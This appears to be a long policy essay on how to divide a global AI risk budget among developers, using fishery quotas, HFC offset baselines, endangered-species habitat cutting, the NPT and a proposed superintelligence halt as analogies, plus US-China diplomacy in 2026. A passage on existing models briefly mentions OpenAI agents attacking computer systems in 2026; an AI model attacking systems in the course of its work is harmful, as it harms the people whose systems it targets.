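Fisheries that introduce individual quotas usually base them at least partly on past catch, which gives fishers a reason to fish hard before the quotas arrive. The jack mackerel fishery of the southern Pacific is a well-documented example. In 2006, countries began negotiating to create a body to protect the fish. The Center for Public Integrity's *Free-for-all decimates fish stocks in the southern Pacific* reports that they decided at the outset to base future national quotas on the tonnage of the vessels each country deployed from 2007 to 2009. Fleets from Asia, Europe and Latin America hurried south, including a 14,000-ton trawler that was then the world's largest fishing vessel. The head of a Dutch-based trawler association admitted that his members had gone because latecomers might be shut out.

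A 2009 statement carried by the New Zealand news site Scoop, *Rules to manage the ghosts of South Pacific fish?*, described the same rush as it happened. Peru had passed a law that let boats already known for illegal fishing operate in its name, which added to Peru's record. Later, when negotiators based voluntary quotas on the 2010 catch, Russia and Peru both claimed what seems to have been the same 40,000 tonnes. Peruvian-flagged trawlers had caught the fish, and a Russian-flagged factory ship had processed them.

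Scientists estimated that the stock fell by 63 percent between 2006 and 2011. The trawler association's admission is good evidence that quotas drew fleets south, but nobody can say how much of the decline the race caused. Lima et al. (2020) cite studies that attribute it to a combination of overfishing, climate and low recruitment (few young fish joining the stock). Unregulated fishing also rewards speed even when no one expects quotas. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian legislators that lobster fishers had invested heavily to maximise their catch without thinking about future quotas.

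The jack mackerel eventually recovered, and Chile now has a healthy stock and a certified fishery, according to *Chilean jack mackerel bust to boom* (2026), published by MSC, which certifies sustainable fisheries. A race among AI developers might do no harm, but if a catastrophe happens, there may be no recovery.

### Refrigerants and their waste gases

Chinese refrigerant makers had even longer to prepare. In 2016 a global agreement to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that strongly warm the climate, based China's limit on its use between 2020 and 2022. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) describes how some producers built plants faster so that they would be running when the baseline period began. The Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported that from 2020 to 2022 producers chased sales volume almost regardless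 of cost to win larger quotas, and people in the industry joked that they lost money on every tonne for three years.

Firms rarely accept three years of losses without expecting something in return, so the losses are strong evidence of motive. They don't show how much the firms would have produced otherwise, especially during a pandemic. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, China used only 85 percent of its cap in 2023, which leaves room for emissions to grow. Part of that room comes from an allowance for older refrigerants that the agreement adds to the baseline, so the race cannot account for all of it.

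A carbon-credit scheme offers better evidence of cause and effect. Under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries earned 11,700 credits for each tonne they destroyed of HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production, and sold the credits to polluters in rich countries. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism*, explain that regulators announced the programme in 2003 but set baselines using production data through 2004, so managers had a year or more to inflate them. Earlier research by Michael Wara found signs that they did.

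Most of these baselines equaled a plant's highest annual refrigerant output multiplied by its lowest annual ratio of waste to refrigerant, with the ratio capped at 3 percent. A plant could raise the output figure by inflating production in a single year, but it could raise the ratio only by being wasteful in every year.

Munnings and colleagues estimated that real reductions that earned no credit nearly offset the scheme's excess credits, because regulators had chosen cautious ratios and kept baselines fixed while production was likely to grow. A risk budget, by contrast, has a fixed total, so C's inflated share comes out of A's and B's, and the additional danger occurs in the years before the rule begins.

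The plants' behaviour after the baseline period is stronger evidence. Lambert Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss then studied Russian factories under a sister scheme, as reported in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Before it could earn credits, one plant created 2 tonnes of waste sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas, for every 100 tonnes it made for sale. Afterwards, it created 16.9 tonnes. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 million to 33 million excess credits.

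Russia approved its own projects. According to *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015), three of the four factories lost the safeguards meant to stop them from producing extra waste to earn credits, and the fourth never had any. This was not a randomized experiment, but demand for the product cannot easily explain why waste rose so much faster than output. The case shows that factories will create a hazard when a rule pays them for it. It is less direct evidence about baselines, since the factories were earning credits for current waste.

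### Destroying what a rule would protect

Landowners who expect an endangered species to be protected have the opposite aim, because they want no record of the species on their land. American law forbids damaging an endangered species' habitat, but a landowner may legally cut down trees the species has not yet reached. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether landowners did this to keep out the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines. Protecting habitat for one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

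A study of 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990 compared plots near many woodpeckers with those near few or none, allowing for the age, value and type of the trees. The estimated chance that an owner would cut a 50-year-old stand was 44.1 percent with no woodpeckers within 15 miles and 50.9 percent with 171 colonies within that distance. Across the region, owners cut an estimated 5,000 to 15,000 extra acres, which under ideal conditions could have housed 25 to 76 colonies.

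This is closer to a causal test than the fisheries evidence, because it has a comparison group. But the woodpeckers were concentrated in one part of the state, so other regional differences might explain some of the gap. The effect was also not statistically significant when Lueck and Michael counted only colonies within five miles. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, where they estimated that owners developed land about a year sooner in response to a published habitat map.

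Lueck and Michael's follow-up (2004) found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had drafted guidelines that halved the acreage required for each colony, and from 1995 it promised some landowners that additional woodpeckers would bring no new restrictions. The timing is consistent with people racing less when they have less at stake, but doesn't prove that they do.

The equivalent in AI would be to finish a dangerous act before it becomes illegal. For example, a developer that expected a limit on publishing model weights might publish its weights the week before the limit took effect.

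### What an AI developer could inflate

How quickly a developer could build up its record depends on what the regulator counts. New data centres take many months to build, but a company that already has the chips can start redundant training runs within days. If deployments count, it can offer an old model for free and gain millions of users. The number of releases is even easier to inflate, since the company can release one model as five products with different names.

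If the regulator counts risk itself, a developer could build up its record by switching off safeguards or overstating its risk. Suppose C persuades the regulator that it created 90 units when it actually created 30. The false claim adds no risk that year, but C receives 37.5 units, enough to continue as before and sell 7.5, while A and B make deep cuts. As with the mackerel, two companies, such as the developer of a model and the firm that runs it for customers, might also claim the same activity.

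The documented cases of racing for a baseline described here all come from other industries. No government has announced a baseline for AI risk, so developers do not yet know exactly what record to build. Rapid growth in computing or frequent releases would not show that they had begun racing, because competition for customers explains both. A jump in activity soon after a baseline is announced would be better evidence, especially if it includes training models that are never used.

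### Closing the window

The obvious remedy is to choose a baseline period that has already ended and announce it before negotiations start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, decided which states counted as nuclear powers using a date that had already passed when states signed it. The United States also used past years when it divided HFC allowances among companies. According to the D.C. Circuit's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the EPA averaged each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019 and gave it allowances in proportion. Congress passed the underlying law in 2020, when companies could no longer change their figures for those years.

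A company may still guess that a rule is coming, or learn the date from an official. Using old dates also hurts companies that have grown since. IGas, an importer that supplied coolant for existing equipment, argued that the old years missed recent growth in its part of the market, and sued to have 2020 included. The agency issued its rule in July 2023, and the court upheld it in August 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear a refrigerant producer's appeal in June 2026, almost three years after the rule was issued, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. AI companies would have far more money at stake and would probably sue too.

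An old baseline works less well for AI than for refrigerants. A company that led the field three years ago may have fallen behind, and D may not have existed. Even records of computing power from that time are patchy. A past date also works only if companies believe it is final. If the regulator plans to update shares from recent activity, the race starts again with each update, and a developer that reduces its risk loses part of its next share.

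Averaging several years reduces the gain from a short burst. With a three-year average, C's one tripled year raises its baseline to 50 units and its share to 25, a gain of 8.3 units instead of 20.8. But the Chinese refrigerant makers knew about their three-year baseline in advance and raced for all three years. Counting only the highest years weakens the protection further. If C triples its risk in three years out of nine, a plain average gives it a baseline of 50, while the American best-three method gives it 90. A regulator could instead count each developer's lowest year, as the waste-gas formula did with its ratios. That would stop short bursts, but it would penalize a developer that paused for a year to fix a safety problem.

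Another option is to count something that companies cannot easily inflate, such as payments from unrelated customers. This would exclude useless training runs, but it would not have stopped the refrigerant makers, who sold products to real customers at a loss. A benchmark, like the 3 percent ceiling for waste gas, would still let a company gain by expanding the activity it covers.

The regulator could also exclude any risk taken after public notice of the rule. The American agency had concerns about using 2020 and 2021, partly because it worried that companies had stockpiled HFCs in those years because they knew about the law. IGas disputed the stockpiling. The judges upheld the exclusion of 2020 because the pandemic had made the year unrepresentative and a change would disrupt the market, so they did not rule on whether fear of gaming would have been enough. For AI, it is also unclear when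 notice begins. Executives and governments may discuss limits for years before anyone drafts a rule, and an early date would exclude much ordinary growth.

Exclusion removes the reward for racing, but a company that has misjudged the date loses nothing by trying. A regulator could penalize the attempt by deducting the extra risk from the company's later shares. If C created 60 extra units after notice, the regulator might deduct 6 units a year for ten years, cutting C's annual share from 16.7 units to 10.7. C would then have a strong reason to hide the extra risk or call it normal growth, and the regulator would have to estimate how much risk C would have created without the announcement.

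## Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty justify a recognised group of AI powers?

Basing shares on a date that has already passed stops developers from racing to qualify, but it can also permanently restrict an activity to those already doing it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, did this for nuclear weapons. It allows five states to have them and commits nearly all the others not to acquire them. Anyone who wanted to reserve the risk budget for a recognised group of AI powers would probably cite the NPT as the model.

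### The bargain

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China qualified, though China did so little more than two years before the cutoff.

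Every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civilian nuclear material. The treaty does not require the five to admit inspectors. In return, Article IV protects every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges those with the technology to help the rest. Article VI obliges all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

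The treaty limits which states may have nuclear weapons, but not how many they may have. When it opened for signature, the United States had about 30,000 warheads and China a few dozen, and neither had to stop building. The world's stockpile rose from roughly 40,000 warheads to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. An AI version of the NPT would therefore also need a ceiling and a rule for dividing the budget among the recognised powers. If X and Y were those powers and split the budget by past risk, they would get the same shares as under grandfathering, and Z would get none. Unlike grandfathering, the NPT model would offer Z a promise that the privilege will end, and access to the technology in exchange for restraint.

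### How a date became a status

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and has had an arsenal for decades, but it could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, by giving up its weapons. Changing the definition of a nuclear-weapon state would take an amendment, which Article VIII allows only with the votes of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state. Any one of the five can therefore block the admission of new members to the group.

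The five did not need to sign the treaty to gain the status. The definition covered France and China from the start, although neither joined until 1992 and France abstained when the United Nations General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968. The roll call for that vote, which the IAEA printed with the treaty, shows four votes against and 21 abstentions, including those of India, Brazil and Argentina.

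The treaty originally gave the non-nuclear states a way to put pressure on the five recognised nuclear powers. Article X called for a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The non-nuclear states had enough votes to extend it a few years at a time and ask for disarmament before each renewal. In May 1995, the parties instead extended it indefinitely. The five made promises in exchange, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Negotiators completed the test ban in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

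The same could happen with a group of recognised AI powers. If the recognition had no end date, or if a majority could make it permanent at a single meeting, Z would lose its main way of holding X and Y to their promises. It would be safer for the status to lapse every few years unless the excluded states voted to renew it. X and Y might refuse to sign on those terms, but Z would at least learn from their refusal that they did not expect to give up the privilege.

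### What the treaty can take credit for

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. Today there are nine. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists 191 parties to the treaty, a count that still includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons.

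Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear-armed states described a danger and was not a forecast, so comparing it with the actual nine overstates what the treaty did. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The main rival explanation is alliances. West Germany and Japan could have built a bomb, but they relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan both explored weapons in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure, Taiwan after it had already ratified the treaty. Governments also have other reasons not to build bombs, which are expensive and may frighten neighbours into building their own.

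These causes are hard to separate because the states most willing to promise not to build nuclear weapons were often those that wanted them least. Iraq and Libya joined the treaty and ran secret weapons programmes anyway. Still, the treaty probably helped. Inspections gave allies evidence to act on, and a government that broke its formal promise faced objections from many states together instead of suspicion from one rival. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991, which suggests that membership had some value for a state that wanted to end its isolation.

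The treaty gave non-nuclear states limits on their rivals as well as promises from the five recognised nuclear powers. Argentina and Brazil were each safer if the other had no bomb, so each had reason to accept an unequal treaty that bound the other. That reason is weaker for AI. If a catastrophe would be global, State Z has much more to fear from X and Y than from neighbours with no frontier developers. The restraint of other latecomers does little for Z unless X and Y reduce their own risk too.

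### The cost of unequal status

Many non-nuclear states came to think that the five recognised nuclear powers had neglected their promise to pursue disarmament while keeping their privileged status. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every party, regardless of whether it had exploded one before 1967. Supporters were partly protesting against a permanent two-tier system, though they were also moved by the human consequences of nuclear war. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. Its supporters have remained in the NPT, so the inequality has reduced goodwill towards the NPT more than it has reduced membership.

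The NPT's parties review the treaty about every five years. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the final breakdown mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran. The American delegation insisted on a statement that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the statement and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

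Disarmament was a longer-running dispute. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, although they disagreed about much else, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. An early draft said that the treaty's indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The last draft omitted this, as well as criticism of states that were expanding or modernising their arsenals. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) likewise blames both the Iran war and the five's resistance to serious talks. Non-nuclear states did keep the language supporting the test ban, despite American objections.

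The promise in Article VI may still have had some value. The world now has about 12,000 warheads, far below the peak, though Washington and Moscow made most of the cuts through their own agreements, the last of which, New START, has expired. Given this record, Z has little reason to rely on a promise to give up a privilege later unless it includes dates and amounts. X and Y might, for instance, agree to transfer 5 units a year to other states from the third year on.

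### Why AI might need recognised powers

The argument for copying the NPT is mostly practical. Only a few states have frontier developers, and a ceiling on global risk cannot hold without them. An agreement between just two of these states would be quicker to negotiate than one among nearly 200 governments, and each would have only one rival to monitor. This argument does not settle whether the incumbents also have a moral claim to their shares.

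The excluded states would need something in return. X and Y could offer Z's hospitals, schools and companies the use of their models at low prices, much as Article IV promises civilian reactors and expertise but not weapons. For a poor country, cheap access to a good model may be worth more than the right to build its own, which would be enormously expensive. X and Y might also pay for independent evaluators, so that Z could check how much risk they were asking it to accept.

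Buying access would still give Z less than Article IV does, because the treaty protects a right to develop and produce nuclear energy as well as to use it. A hospital that relies on a model running on A's servers can lose access after a diplomatic quarrel. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even if security concerns justified that decision, Z would see how easily a government can withdraw access.

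### Where the comparison fails

Governments own nuclear warheads, but companies build frontier AI. Recognising a state as an AI power would therefore not settle how to divide its share of the risk budget among its companies, or whether a new company there could start developing frontier AI. A company might also move its staff and chips to another recognised state. Article I of the treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to transfer their weapons to anyone, whereas an AI company may sell the use of its most capable models to a billion people, most of them abroad.

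The nuclear bargain depends on separating peaceful from military uses. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference. But the same centrifuges can produce both, which is why Iran's programme has caused decades of dispute. The two uses are harder to separate with AI, because a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help someone design a poison. Safeguards can block some requests, but the model still has the ability. If Z accepted only models too weak to be dangerous, it might have to give up many of the benefits meant to reward its restraint.

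AI also spreads faster than nuclear weapons, which only nine states have after eight decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run that only X's companies can afford today would cost about a ninth as much in two years. A group that included every capable state when the agreement began could soon exclude several capable states. Those states would be in India's position, able to do what the treaty reserves for others but unable to join as equals.

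There is also no AI equivalent of a test explosion. A nuclear test is a single event that instruments can often detect from far away. Even this marker is imperfect, since most experts think Israel has a bomb although it has never openly tested one. A regulator could recognise states by the size of their largest training run, their models' test scores or their past risk. If the threshold were 25 units of past risk, X and Y would both qualify. At 35 units, only X would. The states with the most to gain from the choice of threshold would be negotiating it.

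### A halt that binds the leaders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Its technical governance team has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Neither country would be allowed to continue that advance itself. People could keep using existing AI and safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

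Nobody would be allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the proposed limit for its R1 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Inspectors would locate the world's AI chips and check how owners used them. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

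The draft also bans some research, because better methods would otherwise make its limits ineffective. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the most capable model allowed at the start would need only 10²² operations after about 4.2 years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

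The draft agreement answers much of the charge that it privileges the United States and China. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament later, whereas the United States and China would stop at the same time as everyone else. Both would also submit to checks, since the draft supports each country's efforts to verify what the other is doing. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, which few governments would do merely to protect their own companies. The limits are set in computing operations, so officials could enforce them without first deciding how risky each developer is.

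The halt would still treat past and future developers differently. Suppose A trained its best model with 10²⁶ operations before the agreement. A could keep selling that model, while D could not train anything on the same scale during the halt. A could not improve its product much either, but it might not need to. Requiring A to license the model at a low price would help D's customers but would not make D a frontier developer.

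Existing models carry risk as well. The OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems in 2026 were running on an already trained model. Scher and colleagues recognise that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe, governments must control how people run it, as well as the training of new models. If running existing models used 40 units of risk, someone would have to divide those units among the companies that have such models, all of them incumbents. Halting training therefore reduces the amount of risk to divide, but doesn't remove the need for a rule for dividing it.

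Control of the agreement would be less equal than its limits. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it, and the Council could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the coalition can respond quickly, which is sensible when a technical breakthrough might make a limit obsolete within months. But the Council could also raise the limit when its members wanted to resume development, and Z would have no vote. Somebody would also have to judge when the proposed conditions for lifting the restrictions had been met. These include years of success in solving safety problems and a globally monitored development project, similar to what the Baruch Plan proposed for nuclear technology in 1946.

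Enforcement would probably be unequal too. The coalition could use export controls and sanctions against a state that broke the rules, then disrupt its work by other means. The United States and China could do this to Z far more easily than anyone could to them. Letting Z and other excluded states vote on any increase in the limit would give them some protection, while the Council could keep the power to lower it quickly. Even without that vote, Z would be better off than under an agreement that let X and Y continue, because the danger from new models would stop growing.

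### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. In autumn 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they did not agree to limit how capable their AI may become.

Official talks on AI between the United States and China lapsed after a meeting in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them. Before that agreement, the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI was a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

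Trump saw America's lead as a reason not to slow down. The day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump told reporters he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). China's foreign ministry also rejected Amodei's message. Amodei had said that global pacing would require China's cooperation, but in the same essay he wanted to keep restricting China's supply of chips. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) describes the ministry's reply as a response to that attempt to hold China back. The ministry's spokesperson called for "open and inclusive" development (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*). Beijing was objecting to a slowdown that would keep it in second place, so its reply doesn't show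 whether it would accept an equal limit.

In late September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the official Chinese wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to an AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. That same weekend, Trump said the United States would not put "brakes" on AI and that he would "rather not integrate" with China while America was so far ahead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

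Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Speaking to Asia-Pacific leaders the same day, Trump said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but opposed anything that would "control and stifle" it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he rejected "robust regulation". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation", which would be an even more direct objection to an international ceiling.

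The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Such an agreement is easier to reach than a ceiling because neither side has to give up any capability.

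Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged significant global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Even if an incident persuaded the United States and China to cooperate, they would still have to agree on how to split the budget. If X stands for the United States and Y for China, dividing the 100 units by past risk would formalise X's fivefold lead, which Y would have little reason to accept. An equal division would cut X from 150 units to 50 and raise Y from 30 to 50, and X's government would have to defend that at home. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

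## Would the same limit for every developer be fair?

Grandfathering and a recognised group of AI powers both leave State Z with nothing, because both depend on past activity. Treating every developer alike avoids this, but "the same limit for everyone" can mean two rules. Equal division splits a fixed budget B among n developers, so each receives B/n. A fixed ceiling gives each developer the same number of units however many developers there are. With four developers, both rules can give A, B, C and D 25 units each. If a fifth developer arrives, equal division reduces each share to 20 units, while a fixed ceiling still allows 25 each and raises the total from 100 to 125.

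| Developers | Share under equal division | Total risk | Limit under a fixed ceiling | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 25 | 250 |

Equal division keeps the total at 100 units by shrinking every existing developer's share when a new one enters. When a fifth developer enters, each of the other four loses B/n − B/(n+1) = 25 − 20 = 5 units, which gives them a reason to keep it out. If frontier work carries a minimum risk of 20 units per developer, a sixth developer would reduce every share to 16.7 units, and none could operate without buying units from another.

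If each developer has a fixed limit, a newcomer adds to the risk the public bears without lowering the existing developers' limits. A regulator could keep the total at 100 by licensing only four developers, but that would shut out the fifth.

### Fair to companies or fair to people

Equal division requires little more than a list of developers. The regulator does not have to estimate how much risk each developer created in the past, and no developer gains by taking more risk before the rule takes effect. Direct competitors face the same limit, so none can complain that the regulator has favored a rival.

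The cuts would be very uneven. A would have to reduce its risk by 72 percent, from 90 units to 25, while C would have to cut only 17 percent. D wants 10 units and would receive 25. The other 15 would go unused unless the rule gave them to other developers, as some formal division rules do, or let D sell them. At the earlier price of $120 million a unit, D could earn $1.8 billion a year by selling them.

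Equal division also doesn't account for how many people each company serves. A would have 2.5 units per 100 million users and D would have 50. If A's risk rises in proportion to use, it could serve about 280 million of its billion users with 25 units. The rest would have to switch to another company, perhaps B, which would also be making deep cuts.

Equality is an attractive principle mainly because people are one another's equals, and that reason does not apply to companies. State X would receive 50 units because it happens to have two developers, while Z, with more than 15 times X's population, would receive 25. If A and B merged, X's allotment would fall to 33.3 units although nothing had changed for its inhabitants. Equal shares may be fair to the four companies as competitors without being fair to the people who bear the risk.

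### Splitting a company to gain shares

If shares go to companies, an owner can get more of them by creating more companies. If A splits into two firms, there are five claimants with 20 units each, and A's owners hold 40. With k firms they would hold 100k/(k + 3) units, which is 50 for three firms and about 77 for ten. If all four developers split in two, each developer's owners are back at 25 units.

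Under a fixed ceiling for each developer, A's two firms would get 25 units each and B, C and D would keep theirs, so the total would rise to 125. Because B, C and D would lose nothing, they would have little reason to report A.

American tax law once had the same problem. It taxed the first $25,000 of each corporation's profit at a lower rate, so owners divided their businesses into many small corporations. A 1969 law phased the practice out by limiting each group of corporations under common control to a single $25,000 allowance.

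A risk budget would need a similar rule that covers more than majority ownership. Firm A could own 49 percent of a second firm and still appoint its board, or control it through an exclusive contract to supply its model. A spun-off firm might have different shareholders but train its models on A's chips, starting from A's weights. The regulator could make such a firm share A's units for several years.

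It would also have to count the computing power a company uses, whoever owns the chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal to limit computing for AI research, Dean and Larsen (2026) list external computing among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because companies can exploit it without outright deception. They would have each company state explicitly in its public disclosures that it is not exploiting this loophole.

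Group rules also create difficulties. A cloud company may hold large minority stakes in two rival developers. A low ownership threshold would treat those rivals as one claimant, and a high one would be easy to avoid. If Y's government owned five developers, a strict test of control would give them a single share between them, while X's private companies each received one. The rules would also penalise mergers, since A and B's combined share would drop from 50 units to 33.3 if they merged. This penalty might protect competition, but it could also stop a careful company from taking over a reckless one.

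### Ceilings without a total

Companies' current safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds and resemble fixed ceilings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each company applies its framework to its own models, so a new developer adds risk without reducing how much the others may take.

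The limits also differ between companies, because each company writes its own. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model helps novices substantially more than the tools available in 2021 did, while Meta asks whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for American regulation, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that outside assessors could enforce a maximum level of risk, for example that a company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly risk accumulates under individual limits. A company that stayed just under 1 percent a month would run a risk of about 11 percent a year. If their risks were independent, four such companies would together create a risk of 38 percent a year, and a fifth would raise it to 45 percent.

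The same group, the AI Futures Project, has also proposed limits on computing power. Under one option in *How to pace the US frontier*, companies would devote at least 70 percent of their computing to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Larsen and Dean would cap the computing spent on making models more capable at 15 percent of a company's total, compared with 64 percent in their example of a company without a cap. They estimate that the cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by a year, though they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

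A uniform percentage cap gives developers with more chips a larger allowance. If A has a million chips and D has 50,000, a 15 percent cap lets A use 150,000 for this research and D 7,500, which preserves A's twenty-to-one advantage. A can also raise its allowance by buying more chips, so the cap does not fix the industry's total. A can earn money by using its other chips to serve its billion users, while D has few customers and might have to leave many of its chips idle.

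The same computing limit for every developer would be a true fixed ceiling, and it might be practical to enforce. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) explains that chips could contain hardware that permits a licensed amount of computation and then blocks any more until the regulator renews permission. But if every developer were limited to the 7,500 chips that D may use under the percentage cap, A would lose 95 percent of its own allowance, so it would oppose an equal limit much more strongly than a percentage cap.

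### Limits that move with competitors

Some company ceilings can change with the risk from competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 referred to this risk, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

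The reasoning is sound in some cases. If a terrorist can already get the same help from D's model, strict safeguards on A's model may prevent very little. The two risks overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. But as Williams and colleagues point out, this holds only if the terrorist knows about D's model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. The reasoning is even less plausible for loss of control, where a second risky model could double the probability of it happening.

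Suppose all four developers have a ceiling of 25 units, and D runs 40 while the others stay at 25, for a total of 115. If the other three relax their safeguards until they match D, the total reaches 160. Under a condition like OpenAI's, they might stop at 39 units each, for a total of 157. Meta's test, applied literally, might also pass two models that could each enable the same attack, because neither is uniquely responsible.

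Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more people. They acknowledge that AI companies want the option to lower theirs because safeguards take time and money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same dilemma, in which a fixed baseline may put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals are less strict, but a moving one may allow "risk creep".

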